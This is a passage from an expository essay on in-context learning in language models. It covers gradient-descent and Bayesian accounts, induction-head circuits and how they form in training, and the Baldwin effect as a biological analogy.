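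Min and colleagues ran most of their tests on models with 13 billion weights or fewer, which helps explain why the labels mattered so little in their results. Even Pan and colleagues' largest models are small by current standards, so newer models may rely on the pairs more than these results suggest. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that recognition and learning compete during pre-training, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

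Pan and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can acquire a mapping from the prompt. But the mapping involved both sorting reviews into two groups and attaching a symbol to each group, and only the symbols were new. Pan and colleagues concede that models may be connecting patterns in the prompt to concepts from pre-training, which they say could count as an advanced form of task recognition.

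*Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (2026) uses a stricter test. The model must answer for inputs that don't appear among the examples in its prompt. It counts as learning in context only if its accuracy is above chance and significantly higher than on a control prompt with the example pairings broken. A model that merely guesses the most common answer in the prompt would fail, but one that selects a stored rule could still pass.

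### A learning algorithm made of attention

The strongest case for learning comes from a much simpler task, in which one can write down what the network computes. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) set the pattern. Its experimenters invented a new linear function for each prompt, gave a network some points on it, and asked for the value at another point. (Transformers are the attention-based networks behind most language models.)

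The simplest version has one input number and one output number, related by y = w·x. Here w is the slope of a line, not one of the network's weights. Suppose the prompt gives the points (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, followed by a new input x_q. An ordinary learning program would choose w to make this error small:

L(w) = ½ Σ (w·x_i − y_i)²

Gradient descent, the method by which training adjusts a network's weights, needs the rate at which the error changes with w:

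dL/dw = Σ (w·x_i − y_i)·x_i

Starting from w = 0, this rate is −Σ y_i x_i. One step of size η in the downhill direction gives

w = η Σ y_i x_i

and the prediction for the new input is

w·x_q = η Σ y_i x_i x_q

Attention can compute exactly this. In an attention layer, the current token produces a "query", and each earlier token produces a "key" and a "value". The layer multiplies the query by each key to see how well they match, then adds up the values in proportion to the matches. Ordinary attention also converts the matches into positive shares that sum to one, an operation called softmax. Linear attention leaves this out, so its output is

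Σ (query × key_i) × value_i

If the weights make the query equal to x_q, each key equal to x_i and each value equal to η·y_i, the attention output becomes Σ x_q·x_i·η·y_i, which is the prediction after one step of gradient descent.

For the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), with η = 0.2 and x_q = 3, the learning program computes w = 0.2 × (2·1 + 4·2) = 2 and predicts 2 × 3 = 6, which is correct because both points lie on y = 2x. The attention layer gets 0.2·2·1·3 = 1.2 from the first point and 0.2·4·2·3 = 4.8 from the second, and adds them to get 6 without computing the slope. For the points (1, 3) and (2, 6), the same layer with the same weights gives 1.8 + 7.2 = 9, which is correct for y = 3x.

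Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proved the general version, with many inputs and outputs, in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). Ekin Akyürek and colleagues worked on the same hypothesis in parallel in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022). Von Oswald and colleagues describe the Akyürek group's construction as using a chain of layers to carry out one step of gradient descent with weight decay, which pulls the solution towards zero. Their own construction needs only one attention layer.

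One gradient step is a crude method. With the points (1, 2) and (3, 6), the layer above predicts 12 instead of 6, because a step size of 0.2 is too big for these larger inputs. The layer's weights fix the step size η, so it can't change with the prompt. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, training produced a step size that worked well on average.

More layers can improve the prediction, because in their construction each layer also updates the examples, replacing every y with what remains after subtracting the current slope times x. With η = 0.1 and the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), the first layer reaches a slope of 1 and leaves remainders of 1 and 2. The second layer adds 0.1 × (1·1 + 2·2) = 0.5 to the slope, and the third adds 0.25. The prediction for x_q = 3 therefore goes from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25, approaching 6. With the points (1, 2) and (3, 6), the first layer already gives 6, and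 later layers don't change it.

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) stresses that a construction shows a network can do something, not that training will make it do so. To see what training produces, Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random problems, usually with ten examples of ten inputs each, and never repeated a problem. The trained layer made the same errors as one step of gradient descent and used an almost identical linear model. The match held when they changed the scale of the inputs. A network with weights partway between the trained and hand-built ones did equally well.

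This is good evidence for the content claim in that small setting, because the slope comes from the prompt and the network had never been trained on the particular problem. As *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out, such a network behaves on the surface like any standard learning algorithm, taking a set of data and returning predictions. Unlike most such algorithms, this one was itself produced by training.

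### From regression to language models

Unlike these networks, language models use softmax, have layers with other components besides attention, and learn from text rather than paired numbers. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of how in-context learning works. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi addressed the gap between the two kinds of network in a position paper, *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023). A result about networks trained on regression problems doesn't settle their question, since ordinary pre-training might produce a different algorithm, or several.

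Even on regression, gradient descent may be the wrong description. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a second-order method, one that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. In the one-number example, the curvature is Σ x_i², and dividing by it gives

w = Σ y_i x_i / Σ x_i²

For (1, 2) and (2, 4) this is 10/5 = 2, and for (1, 2) and (3, 6) it is 20/10 = 2. A single step now gives the right answer for both prompts, with no step size to tune. Von Oswald and colleagues had also found that deeper networks improve on plain gradient descent by correcting for curvature.

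This dispute matters less for the content claim than it may seem, because gradient descent and second-order methods both fit a line to data, and either would make the network a learner in the same sense. It would matter more if real models used neither method and simply matched the prompt to stored patterns.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, offer a result that does cover ordinary transformer layers. In such a layer, the output of attention goes into a small network whose first operation is to multiply it by a matrix of weights W. Let a be the attention output without the context and a_C the output with it. They looked for a change ΔW that would make the layer behave without the context as it does with it:

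(W + ΔW)·a = W·a_C

The smallest change that does this is

ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of its entries. With single numbers, if W = 3, a = 2 and a_C = 5, then ΔW = 3 × 3 × 2 / 4 = 4.5, and (3 + 4.5) × 2 = 15 = 3 × 5. Reading the context therefore has the same effect as a temporary change to the weights. Dherin and colleagues checked a version of the formula for whole networks on a ten-layer transformer, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

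The formula doesn't prove that the forward pass learns, because it holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random ones a network has before training. A network that can't do anything useful with its context still satisfies it. The network also never computes ΔW, so Dherin and colleagues call the change implicit. They acknowledge that one can write any sequence of weight changes as gradient descent on some suitably chosen error.

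Their experiments are more informative. In small transformers trained on linear regression, they compared the implicit changes with those made by actual fine-tuning (further training of the weights) on the same examples. Both kinds of change reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. They also showed that, with linear attention and suitable weights, the implicit change is exactly one step of gradient descent, as in the derivation above.

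In general, ΔW is different for every token, so no single change to the weights can exactly replace a context. In the one-number example, though, the slope is 2 whatever x_q is. Dherin and colleagues could approximate the effect with one fixed change, fitted to up to 100 queries, but they tested this only on a one-layer network. It is therefore hard to say that a language model has acquired a single new state from its prompt, as a student might learn a formula.

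### When choosing and learning are the same

The Bayesian account and the gradient-descent account are less opposed than they first appear. In the one-number example, one could treat each possible slope as a concept. The network then has infinitely many concepts, and the two points pick out the slope 2 from among them. Fitting a line and choosing among all possible lines are the same operation. In statistics, Bayesian inference with a bell-shaped prior over slopes, centered on zero, and similar noise in the data gives

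w = Σ y_i x_i / (Σ x_i² + λ)

where λ is larger when the reasoner expects smaller slopes or noisier data. With λ = 0 this is the second-order answer.

The answer depends mainly on how large and how general the set of concepts is. Picking one of two stored rules is recognition, while finding a slope of 2.37 among all slopes looks more like learning, though the network must still have the concept of a line. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports work in which transformers behaved like a Bayesian predictor and also generalized to classes of function that pre-training hadn't included, so they weren't just selecting from a list of functions from pre-training.

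There is also evidence that language models aren't Bayesian reasoners. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a finding that they violate the martingale property, which Bayesian learning requires when the order of the data carries no information. Under this property, the average of a reasoner's possible next estimates, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, must equal its current estimate. Suppose a model gives a coin a 70% chance of heads. If its estimate would rise to 73% after heads, it must fall to 63% after tails, because 0.7 × 73 + 0.3 × 63 = 70. If it would instead fall to 60%, the average would be 69.1%, which violates the property.

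This counts against an exact version of the Bayesian account. It does little to support the content claim, because a model could choose among known tasks inexactly. The accuracy of Xie and colleagues' own small network, for example, varied by 10 to 40 points when they reordered the same four examples.

### Three tests of learning

Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, describe a dispute over whether in-context learning results from memorizing vast amounts of data or reflects a real algorithm. Their own experiments support an algorithm, with significant limits. The dispute is partly about what counts as learning. People usually expect a learner to improve with data, generalize beyond what it had already stored, and retain what it acquired.

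In-context learning often passes the test of improvement. Pan and colleagues' large models improved with more examples of arbitrary labels, as the further-trained Qwen model did on its tables, though some other models peaked and then declined. In Min and colleagues' experiments, scores hardly rose after the first eight examples, as one would expect if the examples mainly identified the task.

Generalization is harder to judge. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, used a standard definition from learning theory called probably approximately correct, or PAC, learning. Roughly, a learner passes if

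Pr[error on new examples ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

for small ε and δ, even when the new examples come from a different distribution than the ones it studied. The definition places no restriction on how the learner works, so de Wynter argues that in-context learning fits it mathematically. How well a model meets the condition is a matter for experiment.

He tested four models on nine tasks, such as deciding whether a string of binary digits has an even number of zeros or whether a list of moves solves a maze. He used artificial alphabets so that the models had to rely on the examples, and collected 1.89 million predictions from each model. Average accuracy was highest with 50 to 100 examples, but 100 was the most he tried, so accuracy could peak with more examples than that. With many examples, prompts with random words as instructions did about as well as prompts with sensible instructions.

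Accuracy fell as the test cases became less like the examples, and it differed by as much as 31% between closely related tasks. On half the tasks, simple methods such as decision trees beat the models' average performance. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one.

His models all date from 2024 or earlier, and he excluded models with built-in step-by-step reasoning, so the scores are an outdated guide to what models can do now. The standard is also strict. Ordinary training often fails it, since trained networks commonly do worse on data unlike their training data, yet few people would say that training isn't learning.

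Whether a network retains what it has acquired depends on how long a learner must keep it. A network can use a pairing thousands of tokens after reading it, but a new conversation starts without it. De Wynter contrasts this with most machine learning, in which a learner encodes its data in its weights. Requiring permanent storage seems too strict. Behrouz and colleagues compared language models to a patient with amnesia. Such a patient might work out the rules of a card game, play well all afternoon and remember nothing the next day. We would naturally say that the patient learned the rules and then forgot them.

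The three tests give different results for different systems:

| System | Improves with data | Generalizes beyond what it had stored | Retains what it acquired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator with a memory key | No, it only stores the last number | No | Until someone clears it |
| Program that fits a line | Yes | Yes, to any input, but only with straight lines | If someone saves the slope |
| Frozen network reading a prompt | Often, up to a point | Yes for new labels and slopes; unclear for new kinds of rule | Until the context ends |
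| Network in training | Yes | Often, less so on unfamiliar data | Yes, in the weights |

The frozen network most resembles the program that fits a line, which machine learning textbooks treat as a simple learner. If learning requires lasting storage, neither one learns unless something outside it saves the result.

### What the network acquires from "blick"

With the original prompt, the model acquires very little. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) reports a similar result. Experimenters told a model that people with invented names lived in an invented city, "Kjheergg", and asked where they lived. The base model gave the right city a score of almost exactly zero in every case, which means it was practically certain if the scores are logarithms of probabilities, as they appear to be. A version with further training followed the prompt for three of five names but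 named a different city for the other two, presumably because its weights had stored a different city for them. For one of these names, it was as certain of the wrong city as the base model had been of the right one.

So the prompt supplied a fact, and the network already had the ability to look it up. The same is probably true of "blick" and 7, so the content claim is false for that example if "competence" means the skill of looking things up.

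The prompt in which "blick" adds three doesn't settle the question either, because the Bayesian example above gives the same answers using a rule already in the weights. A better prompt would map 1 to 2.37 and 2 to 4.74, then ask about 3. The attention layer with η = 0.2 correctly gives 7.11. Its weights contain a method for fitting lines but don't favor a slope of 2.37 over any other. The network acquired that slope during the forward pass, and the slope determines its answer for every input, so the content claim has a real basis here. A defender of Mayr's distinction can accept this and still classify the learning as proximate, like the gosling's imprinting.

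The content claim would be harder to accommodate if a network could acquire a kind of rule that its training hadn't prepared it for. The evidence is limited, partly because experimenters need to know what the training text left out. Xie and colleagues knew this because they generated all 10 million tokens themselves, but their networks were tiny. Nobody can be as sure about Trinity Large's training text, where a supposedly new rule may have appeared under another name.

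## Can a mechanism be traced to its training? Induction heads

A language model must have learned in training the lookup skill it uses on the "blick" prompt. Researchers know an unusual amount about how this skill works and where it came from. In small networks, they have read the mechanism out of the weights, watched it form and interfered with its formation. Its main component is the induction head, and it is the best available case for asking whether a mechanism's history helps explain how it works.

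### How the circuit copies the 7

An attention layer contains several heads that run side by side, each with its own queries, keys and values. Suppose the prompt is shortened to five tokens: blick, 7, dax, 3, blick. (A real model would probably split "blick" into pieces, and a real question would be a few words longer.) The network has to predict the sixth token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two heads that can make this prediction.

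One of them, the previous-token head, is in an earlier layer. At each position it attends to the token just before and adds information about that token to the current position's list of numbers. Every token then carries a mark:

| Position | Token | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | blick | none |
| 2 | 7 | comes after "blick" |
| 3 | dax | comes after 7 |
| 4 | 3 | comes after "dax" |
| 5 | blick | comes after 3 |

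The induction head is in a later layer. At position 5, its query comes from the token "blick". Its keys come from the marks, so the query matches the key at position 2. The value at position 2 comes from the token itself, 7. The head carries that value to position 5, where it raises the score of 7 as the next token.

Suppose the match scores 5 and the other four positions score 0. Softmax turns these scores into shares, and position 2 gets

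e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4) ≈ 0.97

so 97% of what the head passes on comes from the 7. The weights of the two heads contain no link between "blick" and any number. They carry out one rule, A B … A → B, whatever A and B are.

A network with a single attention layer can't do this, because its key at position 2 depends only on the 7, which contains no information about the "blick" before it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks, also explains that an induction head needs earlier heads to find the right token.

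The circuit can also be built in more than one way. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that an earlier head finds the previous "blick" and passes on its position, 1, and that the induction head then attends to the next position, 2. The models that Olsson's team trained at Anthropic couldn't work this way, because their design doesn't add position information to the lists that pass between layers.

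### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion weights, and saved copies of each during training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts a token late in the context than one near the start:

score = average error at token 500 − average error at token 50

The score is negative when the context helps, and a larger magnitude means it helps more. The magnitude was below 0.15 early in training, then rose to about 0.4 within a narrow window and stayed there. Since the error is −ln p, a gap of 0.4 means the model typically gave the correct 500th token about e^0.4, or 1.5, times the probability it gave the correct 50th.

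The window ran from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, perhaps 1–2% of training for large models. For the small models, Olsson and colleagues elsewhere put it at 1 to 3 billion. Induction heads formed in the same window in models with two or more layers. In one-layer models they never formed, and the in-context learning score never rose much.

The researchers also compared the model's predictions on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the change. Afterward the model was much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that recurs in the passage. It was worse at the first "Mrs Potter". "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" both times before, so a network that had started copying would wrongly predict "Dursley" again.

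Two changes that coincide may still have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues intervened. They altered the attention layer so that each token's key mixed in the key of the token before it:

k_j → s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_{j−1}

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, during training. With this change, the key at position 2 can contain "blick" without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it sooner. The team also switched off individual heads in the fully trained small models (ablation). In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from the induction heads, by the team's measure.

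They had no ablations for the large models, and they graded their own evidence accordingly:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, ordinary layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

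The researchers had only about 15 saved copies of each large model, so a coincidence in time was more likely to arise by chance. They also saw a possible confound, which is that a network might gain the ability to combine heads across layers during the window. Other mechanisms would then appear at the same time as induction heads.

However, some heads in the 13-billion-weight model that copied random sequences also matched text less literally. One attended to the corresponding word when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another, given made-up lines such as a month and an animal followed by a code number, put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. These examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than copy, but a few examples can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning induction heads account for.

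### What the training text has to contain

The timing of the change doesn't explain why training should favor such a head. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, investigated this by varying the training data. They used Omniglot, which contains 20 drawings of each of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. A 12-layer transformer saw eight characters, each followed by a number label, and then had to label a ninth.

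Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels. But some sequences were "bursty", meaning that the character to be labeled had already appeared three times among the eight, with its label, so the network could copy the label from the context. A second character also appeared three times, so that giving the most frequent label wouldn't work. Names in novels are bursty too, since a surname may occur hundreds of times in one book and hardly anywhere else.

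Chan and colleagues tested the two abilities separately. For in-context learning, they used characters that were not in the training data and labeled them 0 or 1 at random in each sequence, so a random guess would be right half the time. For in-weights learning, they used characters from the training data with no helpful examples in the sequence, so a random guess would be right about one time in 1,600.

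Training on a larger share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and worsened in-weights learning, and so did training on more characters. With 90% of sequences bursty, in-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which the researchers reached by rotating and flipping the drawings. It also improved when a character could have different labels in different sequences, and when its drawings varied more. The last result surprised the researchers, because more varied drawings make the task harder, but the variation hampered memorizing more than it hampered use of the context.

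In these experiments a network was good at one kind of learning or the other, except when some characters were much more common than others, following a Zipf distribution. It then stored the common characters in its weights and could still learn new ones from the context. In a Zipf distribution, the frequency of the item ranked r is proportional to 1/r^a. With a = 1, which is close to the value for many natural languages, the tenth most common character appears a tenth as often as the most common one.

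Recurrent networks, an older design without this kind of attention, didn't learn in context when trained on the same data. So the ability has at least two sources, the training text and the architecture.

Chan and colleagues measured behavior rather than induction heads, which leaves a gap between their result and the circuit. Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, narrowed this gap by reproducing the effects of the data in a minimal attention-only network and tracking its internal activity during training. These measurements can show which internal changes accompany the formation of an induction head, but not which of them cause it.

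### Interfering while the head forms

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, looked for what causes induction heads to form by controlling parts of a network during training. They compare this to optogenetics, which lets neuroscientists control the activity of chosen neurons. Their network had only two attention layers. Each sequence showed two Omniglot characters, each with a label, then repeated one of the characters, and the network had to predict its label.

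They used 50 characters and 5 labels and reassigned the labels at random in each sequence, so the weights had no fixed answers to store. There were 50 × 49 ways to choose and order two characters, 16 label pairs (they held back 4 of the 20 for testing) and 2 possible questions, which makes 78,400 training sequences.

Accuracy first stalled at 50%, above the 20% expected from guessing among all five labels, because the network had learned to pick between the two labels in the context. Accuracy then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed. The network also did well on unfamiliar characters and on the label pairs it hadn't seen.

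A simple model shows why such a jump might happen. Suppose a task requires three quantities a, b and c whose product should be 1, with error

L = ½(1 − abc)²

The push that training gives a is (1 − abc)·bc. If all three start at 0.1, the push on a is about 0.01, because b and c are too small for a change in a to make much difference. If c is held at its final value of 1 from the start, the push on a rises to about 0.1, and if b is held there too, it rises to 0.9. When all three train together, they grow very slowly, then speed each other up, and the error falls suddenly, whereas a learns smoothly if b and c are fixed at 1. Singh and colleagues proved the corresponding result for vectors, then used it as a test. If part of the circuit still learns abruptly while everything else is held in its finished state, that part probably contains smaller parts that depend on one another.

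| Held in its finished state | Left to learn | How the error fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | A plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Marking | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Marking and matching | A small plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Marking and copying | Matching | Closer to smooth |
| Marking and matching | Copying | Smoothly |

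The previous-token head does the marking, and the induction head does the matching and copying. Singh and colleagues conclude that the interaction of these three parts probably produces the jump. Most earlier work had concentrated on matching and assumed that copying was easy. The experiments show that each part forms faster once the others are in place, but they don't establish an order in which the parts must form.

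The division into parts also explains some effects of the training data. With more characters, the network took longer to learn only matching, and with more labels, only copying. Either change delayed the induction head. Singh and colleagues suggest that a language model with a larger vocabulary might therefore form induction heads later, but they didn't test that, and their network is tiny. Still, this is about as close as anyone has come to tracing one feature of a mechanism to one feature of its training.

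### Cruder methods on the way

Language models go through recognizable stages before they develop induction heads. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), by Hoogland and colleagues, divides training into stages using a measure of how the error behaves around the current weights. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists the five stages they found in a language model. The model first learned which tokens commonly follow which, then longer common patterns. Previous-token heads began to form in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. Hoogland and colleagues did not determine what mainly changed in the fifth. This order fits the circuit, since an induction head of this type has nothing to match until previous-token heads have marked the tokens, but observing the order does not show that it was necessary.

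Other networks also use cruder methods first. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on sequences in which each token depends on the one before, with probabilities that differ between sequences. The networks began with uniform guesses, then predicted tokens by how often each had appeared in the context, and only later by how often each had followed the current token. The simpler method may have delayed the networks' learning of the better one.

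*Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes a two-layer network that had to work out from the examples in its context which of T tasks it was facing. At first the network ignored the context and was right about one time in T. Next it attended to the labels in the context but not to the items they belonged to, and its accuracy rose to about 75%. Finally it combined each item with its label, much as a previous-token head does, and reached 100%. The final circuit was the third the network had used for the task, and someone who inspected only the finished weights might find no sign of the first two.

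Theorists have begun to explain when induction heads emerge. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a minimal task and a modified transformer, training can move the weights in only 19 independent directions. In the paper's experiments, three of those directions accounted for the induction head's emergence, and the time until it appeared grew with the square of the context length. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) models how a single head learns the previous-token head's job. The error drops discontinuously with softmax attention, but linear attention behaves quite differently, so some of the abruptness may come from the form of attention rather than the interaction between parts.

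### Which heads do the work in larger models

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most of the in-context learning in large models, but didn't test this by ablation. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ran ablations in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, comparing induction heads with function vector (FV) heads.

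A function vector is a list of numbers that represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Researchers can extract it from certain heads while a model reads examples like "hot, cold". If they add it to the model's computation on another prompt, the model will often do the task without useful examples. To find the heads responsible, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt, making its examples useless, then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts. The head's FV score was how much this raised the model's output for the correct answer.

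They switched off the 1% to 20% of heads that scored highest on one measure or the other, and tested the models on 19 language tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Removing FV heads hurt performance much more than removing induction heads, and the difference grew with the size of the model.

The damage from removing induction heads seems to have come mostly from heads that were also FV heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of FV heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights hurt performance about as much as removing random heads. Removing FV heads while sparing induction heads still hurt performance.

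This conflicts with Olsson and colleagues less than it seems, since the two teams measured different things. Yin and Steinhardt also looked at the gap in error between early and late tokens, which is Olsson and colleagues' measure with the sign reversed. There they found that induction heads mattered more than FV heads in models above 345 million weights, though the difference shrank as models got larger. Induction heads seem to help a model predict ordinary text that repeats itself, while FV heads help it do a task from a few examples.

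The "blick" prompt resembles the first of these more than the second. In the version where "blick" adds three to a number, copying won't help, and FV heads probably matter more. But Yin and Steinhardt's averages over 19 tasks can't establish that, and their largest model has less than a fiftieth as many weights as Trinity Large.

Yin and Steinhardt also looked at checkpoints saved during the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that ended up as strong FV heads had first behaved like induction heads, and none went the other way. One of their conjectures is that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex FV mechanism. The other is that these heads combine induction with another function, and only look less like induction heads as that function grows. The second conjecture is harder to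 reconcile with the finding that removing FV heads that show little induction still harms performance. Neither conjecture has been tested by blocking induction heads during training, as Singh and colleagues' method allows, and checking whether FV heads still form.

### Why the head exists and why it copied 7

The lean version of Mayr's distinction separates the training, which explains why the network has an induction head, from the prompt, which explains why the head copied 7 rather than 3. Researchers have varied both the training and the prompt for induction heads, whereas nobody can rerun a warbler's evolution without winters. Chan and colleagues changed the training data and gave the resulting networks the same kinds of test. Singh and colleagues gave one trained network the same characters with different labels.

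The same text can be part of a mechanism's operation or part of its origin, depending on whether the training program updates the weights after the model reads it. When a finished model reads the *Harry Potter* passage, the earlier "Dursleys" explains why it predicts the later one. Had the passage been in the training text, the same repetition would have been one of many small reasons the induction head exists.

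Explaining the "Mrs Potter" error takes both the mechanism and its training history. The passage accounts for the particular wrong guess, and the circuit accounts for how the network arrived at it. But only the training history explains why a network trained to predict text contains a component that makes its prediction worse here. Copying what came last time is right often enough in ordinary text that training strengthened it, despite the occasional mistake.

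### What the history added

According to the screening-off argument, someone who fully understood a model's weights could explain its answer without knowing the model's training history. Researchers have come close to this in small networks. The Anthropic team worked out the induction-head circuit from the weights of a two-layer model before they studied how it forms.

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend this kind of inquiry for AI in general. They want researchers to study trained networks as biologists study organisms, by finding the working parts and how they are organized. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which mistook an apple for a phone once someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers then found units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding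 gives a constitutive explanation of the error without any account of how the units formed.

In large models, where nobody can read the circuit off the weights, Olsson and colleagues used the training history as evidence instead. They compared themselves to neuroscientists who learn about a part of the brain by watching it develop. The history gave them a good hypothesis but also encouraged too broad a conclusion. Induction heads and in-context learning appeared together, which suggested that the heads accounted for most in-context learning, but ablations of finished models showed that other heads mattered more for learning tasks from examples.

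Training history was more useful for explaining features that look odd in the finished network. Singh and colleagues' network ended up with several strong induction heads, though one was enough. With only the strongest head left on in the second layer, accuracy was 98%, and with only that head switched off it was also about 98%. Tests on the finished weights can reveal this redundancy but can't explain it, so Singh and colleagues retrained the network with a single second-layer head, once for each head. Each head could learn the task alone, but more slowly, which suggests that the network has spare heads because they sped up learning. Training history may also explain an odd feature of FV heads. They score higher on induction than 90–95% of the heads in most of Yin and Steinhardt's models, which would make sense if they started out as induction heads.

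In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, the philosopher Lotem Elber-Dorozko makes a stronger claim for the importance of history. She discusses scientists who train a network to do something people can do, find that its activity correlates with brain activity, and conclude that the brain does it the same way. She objects that the brain may never have been optimized for that ability, which may be a side effect of something else.

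Elber-Dorozko imagines a scientist who has never seen a light bulb, notices that it gives off heat and models it as a radiator. The radiator heats just as well, and both warm up when connected to electricity. But the model misses how the bulb produces heat, because the bulb was designed to produce light. Knowing what a thing was optimized for, and under what other constraints, is therefore evidence about how it works now. She doesn't claim that different histories must produce different mechanisms.

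She writes about models of the brain, so applying her argument to language models is an inference, but it is clearly relevant to research that uses small networks to understand them. Singh and colleagues trained their network on a task that it could solve only by learning in context, and von Oswald and colleagues did much the same with regression problems. Language models are trained to predict text, and their in-context learning arose without anyone designing the training for it. The small networks may therefore be a poor guide to the large ones. Chan and colleagues' design is less open to this objection, because their networks could have solved the training task by memorizing and used the context only when the data favored it.

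The induction circuit itself holds up fairly well against the objection. Researchers have found it in networks trained on text and in networks trained on labeled characters, so two quite different histories led to much the same mechanism. Conversely, GPT-2 and Anthropic's models were all trained to predict text, yet their induction heads seem to work differently because the designs treat position differently. The training objective seems to have constrained this mechanism less than the architecture did. Elber-Dorozko can accept this, because she counts structural constraints as part of a system's history, but it makes the advice less useful to someone who knows only what a network was trained to do.

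Training history is more reliable for ruling out mechanisms than for identifying them. Singh and colleagues reassigned the labels at random in every sequence, so we can rule out a stored list of labels without examining the network's weights. Chan and colleagues' data allow the network either to store labels or to read them from the context, so the researchers needed to test it on characters it hadn't seen. Only a record of the training data can show which characters those are.

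## How learning can steer evolution: the Hinton–Nowlan model

The steering claim, that adaptation in context changes what training later stores in the weights, has an older counterpart in biology. Biologists have argued since 1896 over whether learning can influence which genes spread, even though offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, tested the idea with a simulation simple enough to check by hand. In it, learning first speeds up evolution, then removes most of the selection pressure to encode the rest of the solution in the genes.

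### An idea from 1896

In the 1890s, Lamarck's followers believed that animals could inherit traits their parents had acquired. Complex instincts gave them a good argument, since half an instinct seems useless and a whole one could hardly appear at once. August Weismann's followers denied that changes to the body could reach the germ cells. In 1896 the psychologists James Mark Baldwin and Conwy Lloyd Morgan and the paleontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn each explained how natural selection could produce what looked like Lamarckian inheritance without any acquired trait being inherited. Radick's *The Baldwin Effect and the Potentialities for Thoughtful Darwinism around 1900* describes how Baldwin and Lloyd Morgan discovered they had the same theory when both presented it at a meeting in New York.

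In *A New Factor in Evolution* (1896), Baldwin imagined creatures that hold things with the thumb and fingers on the same side. Some of them learn to grasp with the thumb opposite the fingers, and this proves so useful that the young who fail to learn it die. Because the species survives by learning, there is plenty of time for inborn variations to arise that make the grasp instinctive. The psychologist James McKeen Cattell objected, in *Review of "A New Factor in Evolution" by James Mark Baldwin*, that if the ability to adapt is itself an inborn variation, Baldwin had added nothing to chance variation and natural selection.

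In the 1940s and 1950s, the biologist C. H. Waddington proposed a related process called genetic assimilation, in which a trait once triggered by the environment comes to develop without the trigger. He exposed developing fruit flies to a stimulus that altered their wings and bred from the flies that responded. After some generations, the altered wings appeared without the stimulus. Frozen Evolution's *Learned behavior may accelerate the adaptive evolution due to the Baldwin effect* attributes this to gene variants the flies already had. The stimulus made the variants' effects visible, so selection could act on them.

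Waddington's fly experiments are weaker support than they seem. Mayley (1996) reports in *No Pain, No Gain* that the acquired traits did not help the flies cope with the stimulus that produced them. Waddington also admitted that single mutations caused the change in at least some experiments.

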